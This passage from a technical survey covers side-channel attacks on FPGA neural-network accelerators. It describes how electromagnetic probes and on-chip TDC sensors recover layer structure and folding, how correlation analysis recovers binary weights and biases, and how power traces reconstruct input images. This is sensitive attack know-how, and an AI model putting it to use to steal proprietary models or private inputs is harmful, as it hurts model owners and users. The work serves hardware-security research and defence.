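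Other accelerators that work through a network in sequence leak in similar ways. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source design, runs a network as a series of instructions. An attacker with a TDC on the same chip can tell which groups of instructions are running and recover the dimensions of the matrix multiplications, which reveal the layers. In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) also linked the VTA's electromagnetic emissions to the network's configuration.

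Xilinx's Deep Processing Unit (DPU) is an accelerator whose internal design isn't public. *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* presents SNATCH, an attack on the DPU that learns electromagnetic profiles on a copy of the device and uses them to identify the network architecture running on the victim's device. The VTA and DPU results are for networks with multi-bit weights. They make it plausible that a BNN that runs one layer at a time would also reveal its structure, but binary operations produce a smaller signal.

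### DeepEM

DeepEM, an attack that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, targets binarized networks. It first uses electromagnetic traces to recover the architecture, then approximates the weights by sending images to the accelerator and training a copy of the network on the outputs.

According to Méndez Real and Salvador, Yu and colleagues attacked binarized versions of two convolutional networks, ConvNet and VGGNet. The accelerator ran on a Xilinx Zynq-7000, a chip that combines an FPGA with a processor. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. The attacker starts without knowing the architecture or the weights, but can choose the inputs and observe the outputs.

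In the first stage, the attacker uses patterns in the electromagnetic trace to count the layers and identify their types. The attacker then estimates the number of operations or parameters in each layer from the length of its segment of the trace. Since several layer shapes can fit the same estimate, Yu and colleagues considered only common kernel sizes (1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7) and assumed that layers of the same type share a configuration.

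This last assumption, that all convolutional layers use the same kernel size, reduces the search from 4^6 = 4,096 combinations to four for a network with six convolutional layers and four possible kernel sizes. It is reasonable for VGG-style networks, which repeat 3×3 kernels, but a network that mixes 3×3 and 5×5 kernels wouldn't match any of the remaining candidates.

The second stage doesn't need any more traces. The attacker builds a network with the recovered architecture and trains it to give the same answers as the accelerator. To learn more from each query, the attacker chooses images close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the image would change the predicted class. The procedure, known as margin-based active learning, works roughly as follows:

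1. The attacker sends some images to the accelerator and trains the copy on its answers.
2. The attacker looks for images that the copy finds hard to classify. The margin is the gap between the copy's scores for its two most likely classes, and a small margin means that the image is near the copy's boundary. The attacker can also create such images by altering existing ones slightly, as in an adversarial attack.
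3. The attacker sends these images to the accelerator, adds its answers to the training set and retrains the copy.

A one-dimensional example shows why queries near the boundary are useful. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a secret threshold. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten queries narrow it to about 0.001, compared with about 0.17 on average for ten random queries. The same principle applies to a real image classifier, but the gain is harder to predict because the classifier has thousands of input dimensions and a complicated boundary.

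The attacker can calculate the margin from the copy's scores, so this kind of training doesn't require the victim's scores. The accelerator's final class label is enough in principle, although a full set of scores would reveal more per query. An attacker who sees no outputs could carry out only the first stage. A co-tenant who can only take measurements is in this position unless the victim also offers the classifier as a public service.

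The electromagnetic traces revealed the types, number and approximate sizes of the layers. The approximate weights came from the accelerator's answers to queries, and an attacker who already knew the architecture could run this second stage without a probe. The survey by Méndez Real and Salvador lists DeepEM as recovering both architecture and weights, while the one by Horváth and colleagues lists it under architecture alone. The latter is more accurate as a description of what leaks through the electromagnetic field.

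DeepEM measures success by how well the copy classifies images compared with the original. A copy that performs similarly would be useful to a thief, but this wouldn't show that the weights match. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For this reason, Méndez Real and Salvador treat accuracy of the extracted information and equivalence on the task as separate goals. DeepEM's second stage aims for equivalence on the task. By contrast, in *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*, Ito, Homma and colleagues (2021) used electromagnetic analysis to recover the secret parameters as well as the layers.

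### Why folding confuses an attacker

In a FINN pipeline all the layers run at once, so there are no pauses between them. Folding, which computes a layer's neurons in batches, also makes the size of a layer ambiguous. With 16 processing elements, a layer of 16 neurons computes them all together, while a layer of 64 computes them in four batches. Both layers have 16 neurons at work in any one cycle and may draw similar amounts of power, so an attacker who judges a layer's size from its power alone could mistake 64 neurons for 16.

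The batches do produce a detectable pattern, because the hardware repeats similar work for each one. Two studies used this pattern to recover folding with TDCs. The first appeared in 2022 and forms part of Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (2026). In the second, Lomet and colleagues also recovered the numerical precision. Both studies attacked accelerators generated by FINN, but neither tested a binarized network.

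| | Meyers | Lomet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Fully connected digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons; one convolutional image classifier | One five-layer convolutional digit classifier |
| Weights | Ternary (-1, 0 or +1) | 4 or 6 bits |
| Boards | Two Pynq-Z1 boards, one for profiling and one to attack | One PYNQ-Z2 board |
| Sensor | Five TDCs at 200 MHz | TDC with 128 stages at 100 MHz |
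| Accelerator clock | 100 MHz | 100 MHz |
| Traces | 63,600, each covering one layer | 6,400, or 800 for each of eight configurations |
| Method | Random forest on selected features of the trace | Principal component analysis, then nearest neighbors or a random forest |
| Target | Folding, then the number of neurons | Folding and numerical precision |

The two studies use "folding" in opposite senses. Meyers uses 4× folding to mean that each processing element handles four neurons in turn, so a higher number means less parallel hardware. Lomet and colleagues use 1× folding for the slowest version, which has no parallelism, and 8× for the fastest.

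### From folding to the number of neurons

Meyers first tried to count neurons without accounting for folding. A classifier trained on unfolded layers with 16, 20 or 32 neurons made no mistakes on other unfolded layers. On folded layers, it was right only 48% of the time on the profiling board and 44% on the target board, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding folded layers to the training data raised accuracy on the target board to only 79%.

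The successful attack recovers the folding first. A library calculates 794 statistical features of each trace, such as how strongly it repeats and which frequencies it contains, and the attack keeps the ten most useful. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then picks the most likely folding factor. On the second board, the random forest was right for 98% to 100% of the fully connected traces, including those from the 16- and 32-neuron networks, which weren't in its training data.

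Once the folding was known, Meyers used a separate classifier for each folding factor to count the neurons. For 4× folding, which all four network sizes allow, accuracy on the target board reached 100% with 30 or more features. Some other folding factors make this easier, because FINN requires the number of processing elements to divide the number of neurons evenly. Of the four sizes, only 20 is divisible by 5, so an attacker who detects 5× folding knows without further measurement that there are 20 neurons.

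The 100% figure therefore means that the attack could identify which of four known sizes a network had. A size of 48 neurons per layer, for example, would not be among them. The classifier's accuracy also depended on the types of layer in its training data. When Meyers trained it only on fully connected layers, it identified the folding of the convolutional network 36% of the time. Adding convolutional traces to the training data raised this to 100% on the target board.

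The attack was more robust to changes in temperature and hardware. Meyers trained the classifier at room temperature and ran the target board at 0, 40 and 70°C. The lowest accuracy for any network was 93%. The profiles also transferred from one board to the other, which doesn't always happen with TDCs.

The attack requires knowing when each layer is active. Meyers logged this using extra signals from inside the accelerator, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Meyers reports that Zhang and colleagues' method also found the layer boundaries in these folded networks, with occasional small errors that usually didn't affect the results.

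### Reading a full pipeline

Lomet and colleagues removed the need for layer boundaries. They fed the accelerator a batch of images and ignored the start of each trace, when the pipeline was still filling. They then recorded about 129,000 samples, or 1.29 milliseconds, which is long enough for the slowest stage of the slowest accelerator to finish once. The processor on the same chip was running Linux, which added noise.

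Averaging 800 traces revealed a repeating pattern whose frequency rose in proportion to the parallelism. The pattern wasn't visible by eye in a single trace, so Lomet and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of traces varies and describes each trace with one number per kind of variation. This reduced each trace's 129,000 samples to 12 numbers for the nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares a new trace with the most similar known ones, and to 40 for the random forest.

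From a single trace, the random forest identified the folding correctly 99.7% of the time and the precision 93.7% of the time. Guessing would give 25% for the four folding options and 50% for the two precisions. The hardest case was the 4-bit accelerator without parallelism, where the classifier got the precision right for 82.7% of traces. Averaging four traces raised the overall accuracy to 99.96%. The four traces came from different random images, so the attacker didn't need the victim to repeat an input.

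The method is also fast. Analyzing one trace took 337 milliseconds with nearest neighbors and 421 milliseconds with the random forest, compared with about 110 seconds using the feature library from Meyers's attack. Preparing the classifiers took less than 20 seconds instead of more than four and a half hours. The shorter preparation time makes it practical to profile many more configurations, although the attacker still has to build each accelerator and collect its traces.

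The accuracy figures come from a narrower test than Meyers's. Lomet and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on one board, with one network and one circuit for each of the eight configurations. The vendor's software places and wires the logic differently for each configuration, so the classifier may have learned to recognize these eight particular circuits as well as the general effects of folding and precision. Testing it on freshly compiled versions, or on a second board, would help separate the two.

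Folding should also be detectable in BNNs, because the repetition comes from reusing hardware and occurs at any bit width. The closest evidence comes from Meyers's ternary networks, whose weights take only one more value than binary weights. An attacker who already knows that the victim is a BNN has less to work out about its precision.

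## Recovering the weights

Once an attacker knows which values a circuit adds together, and in which clock cycle, they can start guessing weights. The easiest circuit to attack is an accumulator, which holds a running sum and adds or subtracts one pixel per cycle. The attacker knows the image, so the only unknown in each cycle is whether the circuit adds or subtracts the pixel.

### Guessing one weight

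Suppose the attacker has already recovered a neuron's earlier weights and wants the next one. They can calculate the running sum for any image, and they know which pixel comes next. Four images might give these predictions:

| Running sum | Next pixel | New sum if the weight is +1 | Bits flipped | New sum if the weight is -1 | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
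| 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

In the first row, a weight of +1 changes the register from 0111 to 1000, which flips all four bits. A weight of -1 changes it to 0110, which flips only one.

If the weight is +1 and the measurements contain no noise, the power consumption is proportional to 4, 1, 1, 4, and its correlation with the predictions for +1 is 1.0. To find the correlation for -1, the attacker subtracts the mean, 2.5 for both lists. The measurements become 1.5, -1.5, -1.5, 1.5, and the predictions for -1 become -1.5, 1.5, -0.5, 0.5. The products add up to -3, and the squares add up to 9 and 5, so r = -3/√(9·5), or about -0.45. The attacker chooses +1 because its correlation is higher.

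Both guesses predict an average of 2.5 flips, so average power wouldn't have distinguished them. They differ only in which images should draw more power.

Four images would be far too few in practice. If two unrelated lists each contain four normally distributed numbers, their correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between -1 and +1, so more than half the time it is at least as far from zero as -0.45.

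An attacker can't learn a weight from a black pixel, because the pixel's value is 0 and the sum stays the same whatever the weight is. MNIST digits have black borders, so an attacker who only saw ordinary digits couldn't recover the weights for the border pixels. Random images avoid this problem.

### Guessing several weights together

An attacker can also guess several weights at once. Take an 8-bit accumulator that starts at zero and receives the pixels 3 and 5. Two weights allow four guesses, and each predicts a different number of flips when the second pixel arrives:

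| Guess | Change in the running sum | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 to 8 | 3 |
| +1, -1 | 3 to -2 | 7 |
| -1, +1 | -3 to 2 | 8 |
| -1, -1 | -3 to -8 | 2 |

The circuit stores negative numbers in two's complement. To negate a number, it inverts every bit and adds 1, so 2 is 00000010 and -2 is 11111110. A sum that crosses zero therefore flips almost the whole register. In a 20-bit register, the two middle guesses would predict 19 and 20 flips, while the other two would still predict 3 and 2. An attacker who can choose the images could make the second pixel brighter than the first, so that the sum crosses zero only if the two weights differ.

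Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, describe a BNN accelerator with a single adder and a 20-bit accumulator. It takes 2.8 million cycles to classify an image, or roughly one cycle per weight. They model its power consumption in the fourth cycle as

M = HD(w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃)

where HD is the Hamming distance, the p's are pixels and the w's are weights. The formula contains four unknown weights, so the attacker has 2^4 = 16 guesses to test.

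A group of n unknown weights has 2^n possible combinations, so the attacker has to recover a neuron's weights in small groups. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues propose recovering the first n weights from the nth sum, then treating that sum as known and moving on to the next n. With groups of three, a neuron with 784 inputs takes 261 rounds of eight guesses and one round of two, or 2,090 guesses in total, compared with 2^784 for guessing all the weights at once. Recovering one weight at a time takes only 1,568 guesses, but it requires a circuit that stores the sum after every weight.

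Horváth and colleagues note that attacks on other kinds of network also have to recover weights in order, because each partial sum depends on all the weights before it. They add that different weights can lead to the same predicted power. For example, with an input of 5, weights of 3 and 6 give products of 15 and 30. Both products contain four 1 bits in binary, so a power model that counts the 1 bits predicts the same power for both weights.

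A Hamming-distance model of the running sum can distinguish a weight from its double. For example, if the sum was 1, adding 15 gives 16 and flips two bits, while adding 30 gives 31 and flips four. Binary weights can't be confused this way, since no weight is double another, but they can be confused with their negatives.

### Attacking an adder tree

Dubey and colleagues tested the method on the digit classifier from *MaskedNet*, whose adder tree sums 784 pixels in parallel. The accelerator ran on the Xilinx Kintex-7 FPGA of a SAKURA-X, a board designed for side-channel experiments.

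Every register in this tree holds a sum that depends on more than one weight. Dubey and colleagues attacked the second-level registers, which each combine four weighted pixels, so they had 16 possible combinations of weights to test. They ran the accelerator on random images that the attacker knew, predicted the power consumption for each combination and compared the predictions with the traces.

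Because the tree is pipelined, each predicted Hamming distance depends on the weights of two successive neurons. Dubey and colleagues propose starting with the first neuron of the first layer and working forward. In this order, the attacker always knows the earlier neuron's weights when attacking the next.

The correct guess crossed the 99.99% confidence threshold after about 45,000 traces according to the text, or about 40,000 according to the plot's caption. After 100,000 traces, only the correct guess and its negation stood out.

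The other 14 guesses may still have correlated somewhat with the traces, because a guess with three of the four weights right should predict some of the same bit flips as the correct one. At 100,000 traces, the threshold is roughly 3.9/√100,000, or 0.012, and the correct guess had a correlation of about 0.018. A guess with half that correlation would have stayed below the threshold. With more traces, partly correct guesses might cross it too, and the attacker would have to compare peak heights.

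Much of the difficulty probably comes from the tree's parallelism. A ten-level tree with 784 inputs has about 790 registers, which can all switch in the same cycle. If they contributed equally and independently to the variation in power, the SNR for any one register would be about 1/790. The estimate n ≈ 15/SNR then gives around 12,000 traces, even without electronic noise. The calculation is crude because the registers have different widths and the rest of the circuit also draws power, but the estimate is within a factor of four of the measured result.

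Collecting this many traces needn't take long. The unprotected accelerator needs 3,192 cycles per image and ran at 24 MHz, so it processes 45,000 images in about six seconds. Transferring the traces from the oscilloscope would add to this. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues point out that cryptographic devices usually replace their keys from time to time, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect for each key. A deployed neural network normally has no such mechanism.

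The attacker can recover the weights without seeing the network's outputs, which someone copying a network by querying it would need. But the attacker must know the network's architecture and implementation details, as Méndez Real and Salvador note.

The attack on the unprotected accelerator recovered one group of four weights. Dubey and colleagues say that an attacker could repeat the process for every neuron in every layer, but the network has about 2.9 million weights, so nearly all of that claim is extrapolation. The extrapolation is fairly safe for the rest of the first neuron, because the same traces also contain the leakage from the other 195 second-level registers. Testing all 196 registers would take 196·16 = 3,136 guesses. Later layers are harder to predict because the attacker has to calculate their input activations from weights already recovered, so mistakes can carry forward.

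### Why the opposite guess also shows a peak

The second peak in the *MaskedNet* experiment belonged to the guess with all four signs reversed. Dubey and colleagues attribute it to signed multiplication, and the reason lies in how two's complement works. Reversing all four weights turns a sum B into -B, which has the same bits as B - 1 with every bit inverted. If the register has W bits and previously held A, then

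HD(A, -B) = W - HD(A, B - 1)

Subtracting 1 from a number usually changes only one or two of its bits, so HD(A, B - 1) is close to HD(A, B). The reversed guess therefore predicts few flips when the correct guess predicts many, and vice versa. In an 8-bit register that starts at zero, loading 1, 7 and 15 flips 1, 3 and 4 bits, while loading -1, -7 and -15 flips 8, 6 and 5. Each pair adds to 9, so the two lists correlate at exactly -1. Even numbers make this inverse relationship less exact.

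Both guesses should therefore produce peaks of similar height but opposite sign. With a shunt resistor, more flips should mean a higher reading, so the attacker keeps the guess with the positive peak. If the amplifier might invert the signal, the attacker can check the sign on an operation whose data they already know. Dubey and colleagues say the false peak doesn't affect the attack, which is reasonable as long as the attacker can establish the sign.

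An accumulator presents a different problem because reversing every weight in the guess changes the sign of both the old sum and the new one. Inverting the bits of both numbers leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the two opposite guesses make very similar predictions. In the example with pixels 3 and 5, the guesses (+1, +1) and (-1, -1) predict 3 and 2 flips, while the mixed guesses predict 7 and 8. The peaks for opposite guesses have the same sign, and noise could hide the difference in their heights.

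The attacker can resolve this by looking one cycle earlier, when the first pixel arrives and the register changes from zero. Changing from 0 to 3 flips two bits, while changing from 0 to -3 flips seven. Knowing the first weight leaves only one possible guess in each reversed pair.

In later layers, the inputs are also binary, and each individual product is the XNOR of a weight and an activation. Flipping the weight always flips the product, so the two guesses for a weight make opposite predictions about that bit. Their correlations with the measurements differ only in sign, so the attacker has to rely on the sign to tell them apart.

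### Biases

To copy a neuron, the attacker also needs its bias, which is an integer in the *MaskedNet* design. The circuit adds the bias after the tenth level of the adder tree, just before the activation function, so the attacker must know all 784 of the neuron's weights to predict the result. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues describe the same dependency in their single-adder design, which adds the bias in cycle 785.

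Once the attacker knows the weights, they can calculate the sum S for each image and test candidate values of the bias b by predicting the bits of S + b. If the bias could be any integer from -128 to 127, this would take up to 256 guesses, many more than for a group of weights, but the attacker only has to do it once per neuron.

The attacker can also find the bias from the activation function, which outputs a single bit that depends on whether S + b is negative. Suppose the bias is -40. An image with S = 30 gives a negative result, and one with S = 50 gives a positive result. If the bias were -20, both results would be positive. Only images with sums between 20 and 40 give different results for these two biases, so the attacker should choose images whose sums are close to the suspected threshold.

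The attacker doesn't always need the exact bias. In a hidden layer with 1,024 inputs of +1 or -1, the sum is always even. If a neuron outputs +1 when the sum plus the bias is zero or more, biases of -41 and -42 both require a sum of at least 42, so the neuron behaves identically with either one.

Maji and colleagues used a similar threshold method on microcontrollers, which carry out one operation at a time. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the team looked for the input at which a neuron's total changes sign. This input exists only when the weight and bias have opposite signs, so the other cases need a different procedure. The team exactly recovered the weights and biases of two-layer digit classifiers that used binary or fixed-point numbers.

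Maji and colleagues' results don't apply directly to FPGAs. Their method depends on timing individual operations, which isn't possible when hundreds happen at once. They also switched off the microcontroller's peripherals to make the power traces clearer.

### Two trace counts for one attack

The abstract of *MaskedNet* states that attacks on the unprotected implementation can succeed with far fewer traces, only 200. This number comes from a second experiment, on a version of the accelerator that Dubey and colleagues had built to resist such attacks by mixing random numbers into the calculations. They turned off the random number generator, which they say makes the design no more secure than an unprotected one.

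| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Original accelerator | Protected accelerator with its random numbers turned off |
| Points attacked | Second level of the adder tree | Second level of the adder tree, first neuron's activation, first neuron of the output layer |
| Traces to reach 99.99% confidence | About 40,000 to 45,000 | About 200 |

The difference is a factor of 200 or more, and the paper doesn't explain it. If both attacks used the same confidence threshold, the correlation was about 0.018 in the first experiment, where the leakage model explained about 0.03% of the variation in power, and about 0.28 in the second, where it explained about 8%.

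There are several possible reasons. The protected circuit uses different registers in its adder tree and sends each set of inputs through the tree in two passes. When the random numbers are off, one pass carries only zeros, so registers may switch in a more predictable pattern. The paper also doesn't specify which of the three points the 200-trace result refers to. It may be the activation function, since the second-order attack plotted alongside it targeted that point.

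The figure of 45,000 better indicates how hard it is to recover weights from the original adder tree, because it applies to that circuit. The 200-trace result shows that the number of traces needed can depend heavily on the circuit, even when the board and the network stay the same. The second experiment also found clear peaks for the correct values at all three points, including a bias, which the first experiment didn't test.

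### Weights from automatically generated hardware

Dubey and colleagues attacked circuits they had designed themselves, while Ito and colleagues attacked a BNN accelerator produced with two existing high-level synthesis tools, the open-source GUINNESS and Xilinx's commercial SDSoC. Such tools turn a program-like description into a circuit. An attacker who knows that a product was built with them could generate similar accelerators with known weights and study how they leak.

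Ito and colleagues used the FPGA's electromagnetic field to identify the network's layers from a single trace, then to recover the secret weights. Horváth and colleagues classify the second stage as differential analysis that ranks the two possible values of each one-bit weight, using inputs the attacker knows. The attack requires less prior knowledge than the one on the adder tree because it also recovers the architecture.

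Between these two stages, the attacker also determines the kernel size with a t-test. This test measures whether two groups of traces differ by more than chance would explain:

t = (m₁ - m₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average at one instant, s² its variance and n the number of traces. An attacker could change a single pixel between the two groups and look for the instants when t becomes large. If the kernel moves one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the edges of the image contributes to one output with a 1×1 kernel and to nine with a 3×3 kernel. The number and timing of these instants would therefore indicate the kernel's size.

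Convolutional layers have two features that could make their weights easier to recover. First, a 3×3 kernel has only nine weights for each input channel, so an attacker has just 2^9 = 512 guesses to test, even if the hardware stores only the complete sum for that channel. Second, the circuit reuses those weights at every position. A 28×28 image has 676 complete 3×3 windows, so one run contains 676 calculations with the same nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight only once per image. If the attacker can locate these calculations in the trace, and the noise varies independently between them, one trace could provide as much information as hundreds. The advantage shrinks if the hardware processes many kernels or windows at once.

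An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Machine Learning and Hardware security* (Aydin, Aysu and colleagues, 2020), demonstrated model extraction from electromagnetic measurements and then discussed watermarks, which a network's owner can use to prove that a copy is stolen. Horváth and colleagues list this attack, too, as targeting a BNN on an FPGA, with the same one-bit ranking of weights.

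The attack by Ito and colleagues is important mainly because general-purpose tools produced the hardware. They say their results show how an attacker may recover "secret weights used in the network", which is a narrower claim than recovering a complete copy. DeepEM did produce a working substitute, but its weights came from training on the victim network's outputs.

### Weights from a sensor on the same chip

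Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues say they were the first to recover a BNN's weights without physical access to the FPGA. They again used the SAKURA-X board, but instead of an adder tree they attacked a multiply-accumulate unit, which adds one weighted pixel per cycle to a running sum. They measured it with a TDC on the same chip and, for comparison, with an oscilloscope.

The attack targeted the first three weights together, which gave eight possible combinations to test. It needed 400 oscilloscope traces or 25,000 TDC traces. These trace counts correspond to correlations of about 0.20 and 0.025, so the TDC signal was roughly one-eighth as strong by this measure.

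Both results depend on the 256 identical copies of the unit on the chip. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues say the signal from a single unit is weak because a multiply-accumulate unit is small compared with a circuit such as AES, and because the Kintex-7 draws less power per cell than the older Spartan-6 FPGA that researchers often use. Even AES changed the voltage by only about 1 millivolt on this board, although its ten rounds were clearly visible. The team therefore added copies until the difference between an idle and an active circuit became noticeable.

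A real accelerator may well have 256 multiply-accumulate units, but they would hold different weights and obscure one another's signals. The experiment shows that a TDC can pick up the relevant signal, but it gives little indication of how many traces an attack on a working accelerator would need.

Timing was also easier than it would be for a real attacker. The sensor and the victim started simultaneously, so the same calculation appeared at the same place in every trace. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues acknowledge that a co-tenant can't see when the victim starts. They suggest recording at random times and then aligning the traces using the sharp drop in the sensor's reading at each addition.

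If the traces were imperfectly aligned, the attack would need many more of them. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues cite a rule that if the target operation occurs at the expected time in only one in every k traces, the attack needs k² times as many. If half the traces were misaligned, it would need 100,000 traces instead of 25,000. The right addition could be difficult to find because each one causes a similar drop, and an attacker who was off by one cycle would compare the prediction with the wrong sum.

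The experiment recovered three weights. In principle, the attacker could recover the next three, because the calculation has the same form and the earlier sum is now known, so extrapolating to the neuron's other weights seems reasonable. The larger claim, that a co-tenant could steal a network's weights, also requires the attack to work on a complete accelerator, whose other circuits would be running at the same time.

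The co-tenant must also know the victim's input images. This is plausible if the victim runs a public classification service, since the attacker can submit images to it. For other cases, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues suggest first recovering the inputs with an existing side-channel attack. That would probably not be accurate enough, because the leakage model depends on exact pixel values. If the running sum is 5 and the next pixel is 2, a weight of +1 flips one bit and a weight of -1 flips two. An attacker who mistakes the pixel for a 1 would expect two flips for +1 and one for -1, and many such errors would weaken the correlation for the correct guess.

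## Recovering input images with an oscilloscope

An attacker can also recover the input image from the first layer's power consumption. Wei and colleagues did this in 2018 without knowing the weights. They attacked a BNN, although their paper's title refers to convolutional networks in general. The BNN used the design from *Accelerating Binarized Convolutional Neural Networks with Software-Programmable FPGAs* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2017) and ran on a Spartan-6 FPGA on a board made for side-channel experiments.

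Wei and colleagues built two four-layer digit classifiers, each with 64 kernels in the first layer. One used 3×3 kernels and classified 99.42% of the MNIST test images correctly. The other used 5×5 kernels and reached 99.27%.

### Why the first layer

The first layer handles the raw image and uses few pixels at a time, because the line buffer moves the kernel's window across the image one column per cycle. The power in each cycle depends on how the window's contents change, and therefore on the pixels in both the old and new windows. For a K×K kernel, the two windows together cover K rows and K + 1 columns, or K·(K + 1) pixels. This gives 12 pixels for a 3×3 kernel and 30 for a 5×5 kernel.

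Even 12 pixels are too many to guess by brute force, because each has 256 possible values, which gives 256^12, or about 7.9·10^28, combinations. Wei and colleagues describe two attackers who avoid this search. The passive attacker only tries to tell whether the pixels in the window are alike. The active attacker, who had access to the accelerator beforehand, compares its power consumption with a table of known examples.

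The search would be much smaller if the designer also binarized the image, as Umuroglu and colleagues did for their MNIST networks. Twelve one-bit pixels have only 4,096 combinations, although each pixel would produce a weaker signal. Wei and colleagues didn't test this case.

### From a raw trace to power per cycle

Both attacks need a single power value for each clock cycle. Wei and colleagues get these values from the oscilloscope trace in four steps:

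1. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above 60 MHz, which contain most of the oscilloscope's noise.
2. A correction restores the constant part of the signal, which the board's amplifier blocks.
3. The attacker picks out a typical one-cycle pulse by hand and computes its correlation with every position in the trace. The positions with the highest correlation mark the clock cycles.
4. The attacker fits a charging and discharging curve to each cycle, works out how much of its signal spills into later cycles, and moves that part back to where it belongs.

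The second step is necessary because the amplifier circuit gradually loses track of a steady voltage. It acts as a high-pass filter with a cutoff of about 250 Hz, which corresponds to a time constant τ of 640 microseconds. A run lasts about 70 microseconds, so by the end a constant signal would have faded to e^(-70/640), or about 90% of its true value. When the signal stopped, the reading would drop to about 10% below zero. To correct this, Wei and colleagues add back a weighted sum of the earlier samples:

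r(n) = x(n) + (T/τ) · Σ x(i) · e^(-(n-i)T/τ), summed over all i < n

Here x is the recorded signal, r is the restored signal and T is the time between samples, 0.4 nanoseconds. In the constant-signal example, the correction restores the final reading to more than 99% of its true value.

The fourth step matters most where the image changes from bright to dark. Suppose 30% of each cycle's signal arrives one cycle late, and a busy cycle of 10 units precedes a quiet one of 2 units. Ignoring anything left over from before the busy cycle, the trace would show 7 units for the busy cycle and 4.4 for the quiet one, with 1.4 of its own and 3 from the busy cycle. The attacker could easily mistake the quiet cycle for a moderately busy one.

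### Separating the digit from its background

When the pixels in the window are all the same, moving the window by one column flips few bits, so power consumption is low. The passive attacker therefore treats low-power cycles as background and all others as part of the digit, which produces a black-and-white silhouette.

The attacker still has to decide what counts as low, and the measured values have no clear gap between background and digit. Wei and colleagues expected the background cycles to cluster at low power and the others to spread out over a wide range. They sort the cycles into a histogram and place the threshold P_T at the steepest drop:

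P_T = argmax [C(P - B) - C(P)]

C(P) is the number of cycles in the bin at power P, and B is the width of a bin. If successive bins contained 90, 210, 240, 70 and 50 cycles, the steepest drop would be from 240 to 70, and the attacker would place the threshold there.

For Wei and colleagues' example image, this rule gives a threshold of 0.5 on their power scale. To check the choice, they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 3.0 and fed the recovered images to a separate digit classifier, which is 99.2% accurate on ordinary MNIST images. The classifier did best at a threshold of 0.5 with one kernel, recognizing 81.6% of the images, and at 0.3 with another, recognizing 81.8%. The rule therefore finds a nearly optimal threshold without knowledge of the image, and it hardly matters which kernel the attacker measures.

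As a result, the attacker needs only one trace, recorded while the accelerator applies one kernel. This is a major advantage because private inputs rarely repeat. Horváth and colleagues note that a security camera in a natural setting never records exactly the same frame twice, so an attacker can't average several runs. The attack is also quick. Recording the trace took about 6 seconds, extracting the power values 5.7 seconds and drawing the silhouette 0.01 seconds. Moini and colleagues later applied a similar threshold to measurements from an on-chip sensor.

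Across 500 test images, the classifier recognized 81.6% of the silhouettes recovered from the 3×3 network and 64.6% of those from the 5×5 network.

### Why larger kernels blur the digit

The difference arises because a single bright pixel keeps a whole window from looking like background. The attacker therefore marks nearby black pixels as part of the digit, and the strokes come out too thick.

If each cycle determines one pixel of the silhouette, a vertical line one pixel wide appears about three pixels wide with a 3×3 kernel and five with a 5×5 kernel. Gaps shrink by the same amount, so a four-pixel gap between two strokes would shrink to two pixels with the smaller kernel and disappear with the larger one.

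The errors follow this pattern. With 5×5 kernels, recognition fell most for the digits 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For example, the classifier often labeled a thickened 1 as an 8. It recognized about 90% of the real 8s, but it also labeled many other digits as 8, so an attacker has less reason to trust that label.

The classifier was trained on ordinary digits. An attacker could train a new classifier on artificially thickened digits, and it would probably recognize more than 64.6% of the silhouettes, but it couldn't restore gaps that had closed completely.

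### Matching power to known pixels

The active attacker tries to recover the gray level of each pixel. One power value can't identify 12 pixels, but the accelerator applies all 64 kernels to the same image, and each kernel produces a different value for the same window.

To see why this helps, suppose an image has only two pixels and the power depends only on their weighted sum. The pixel pairs (100, 20) and (20, 100) both give 120 when the weights are +1 and +1, so the attacker can't tell them apart. With weights of +1 and -1, they give 80 and -80.

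Wei and colleagues used nine of the 64 kernels, which gave them a list of nine power values, or power vector, for each cycle. The attacker doesn't need to know the kernels' weights, but the kernels must run in the same order during profiling and the attack. Running them in a random order would therefore be an obvious defense.

During profiling, the attacker runs known images through the accelerator and records the 12 pixel values for each cycle in a table, alongside the power vector they produced. Wei and colleagues built this table, which they call a power template, from 300 MNIST images. It took up 44 MB and, at 784 cycles per image, would contain about 235,000 entries.

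During the attack, Wei and colleagues split the nine values in the power vector into three groups of three. For each group, they collected every template entry within a certain distance of the measurement, then kept only the entries that appeared in all three lists. They found that simply choosing the entry with the closest power vector easily fails, because the template covers only a tiny fraction of the possible pixel combinations.

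A tighter distance limit leaves fewer candidates but can exclude the most accurate ones. Wei and colleagues chose a limit of 1.0, with which each group returned an average of 5,890 candidates and 1,571 survived all three. A limit of 0.1 left only 48, but the best of these was nearly three times as far from the true pixels as the best candidate under the looser limit, and many cycles had no match.

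The attacker then has to choose among these candidates. Neighboring windows overlap, so a pixel away from the edges of the image belongs to the 12-pixel regions of 12 different cycles, and the candidates chosen for those cycles should agree on its value. The reconstruction works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a cycle at random and places one of its candidates on a blank image.
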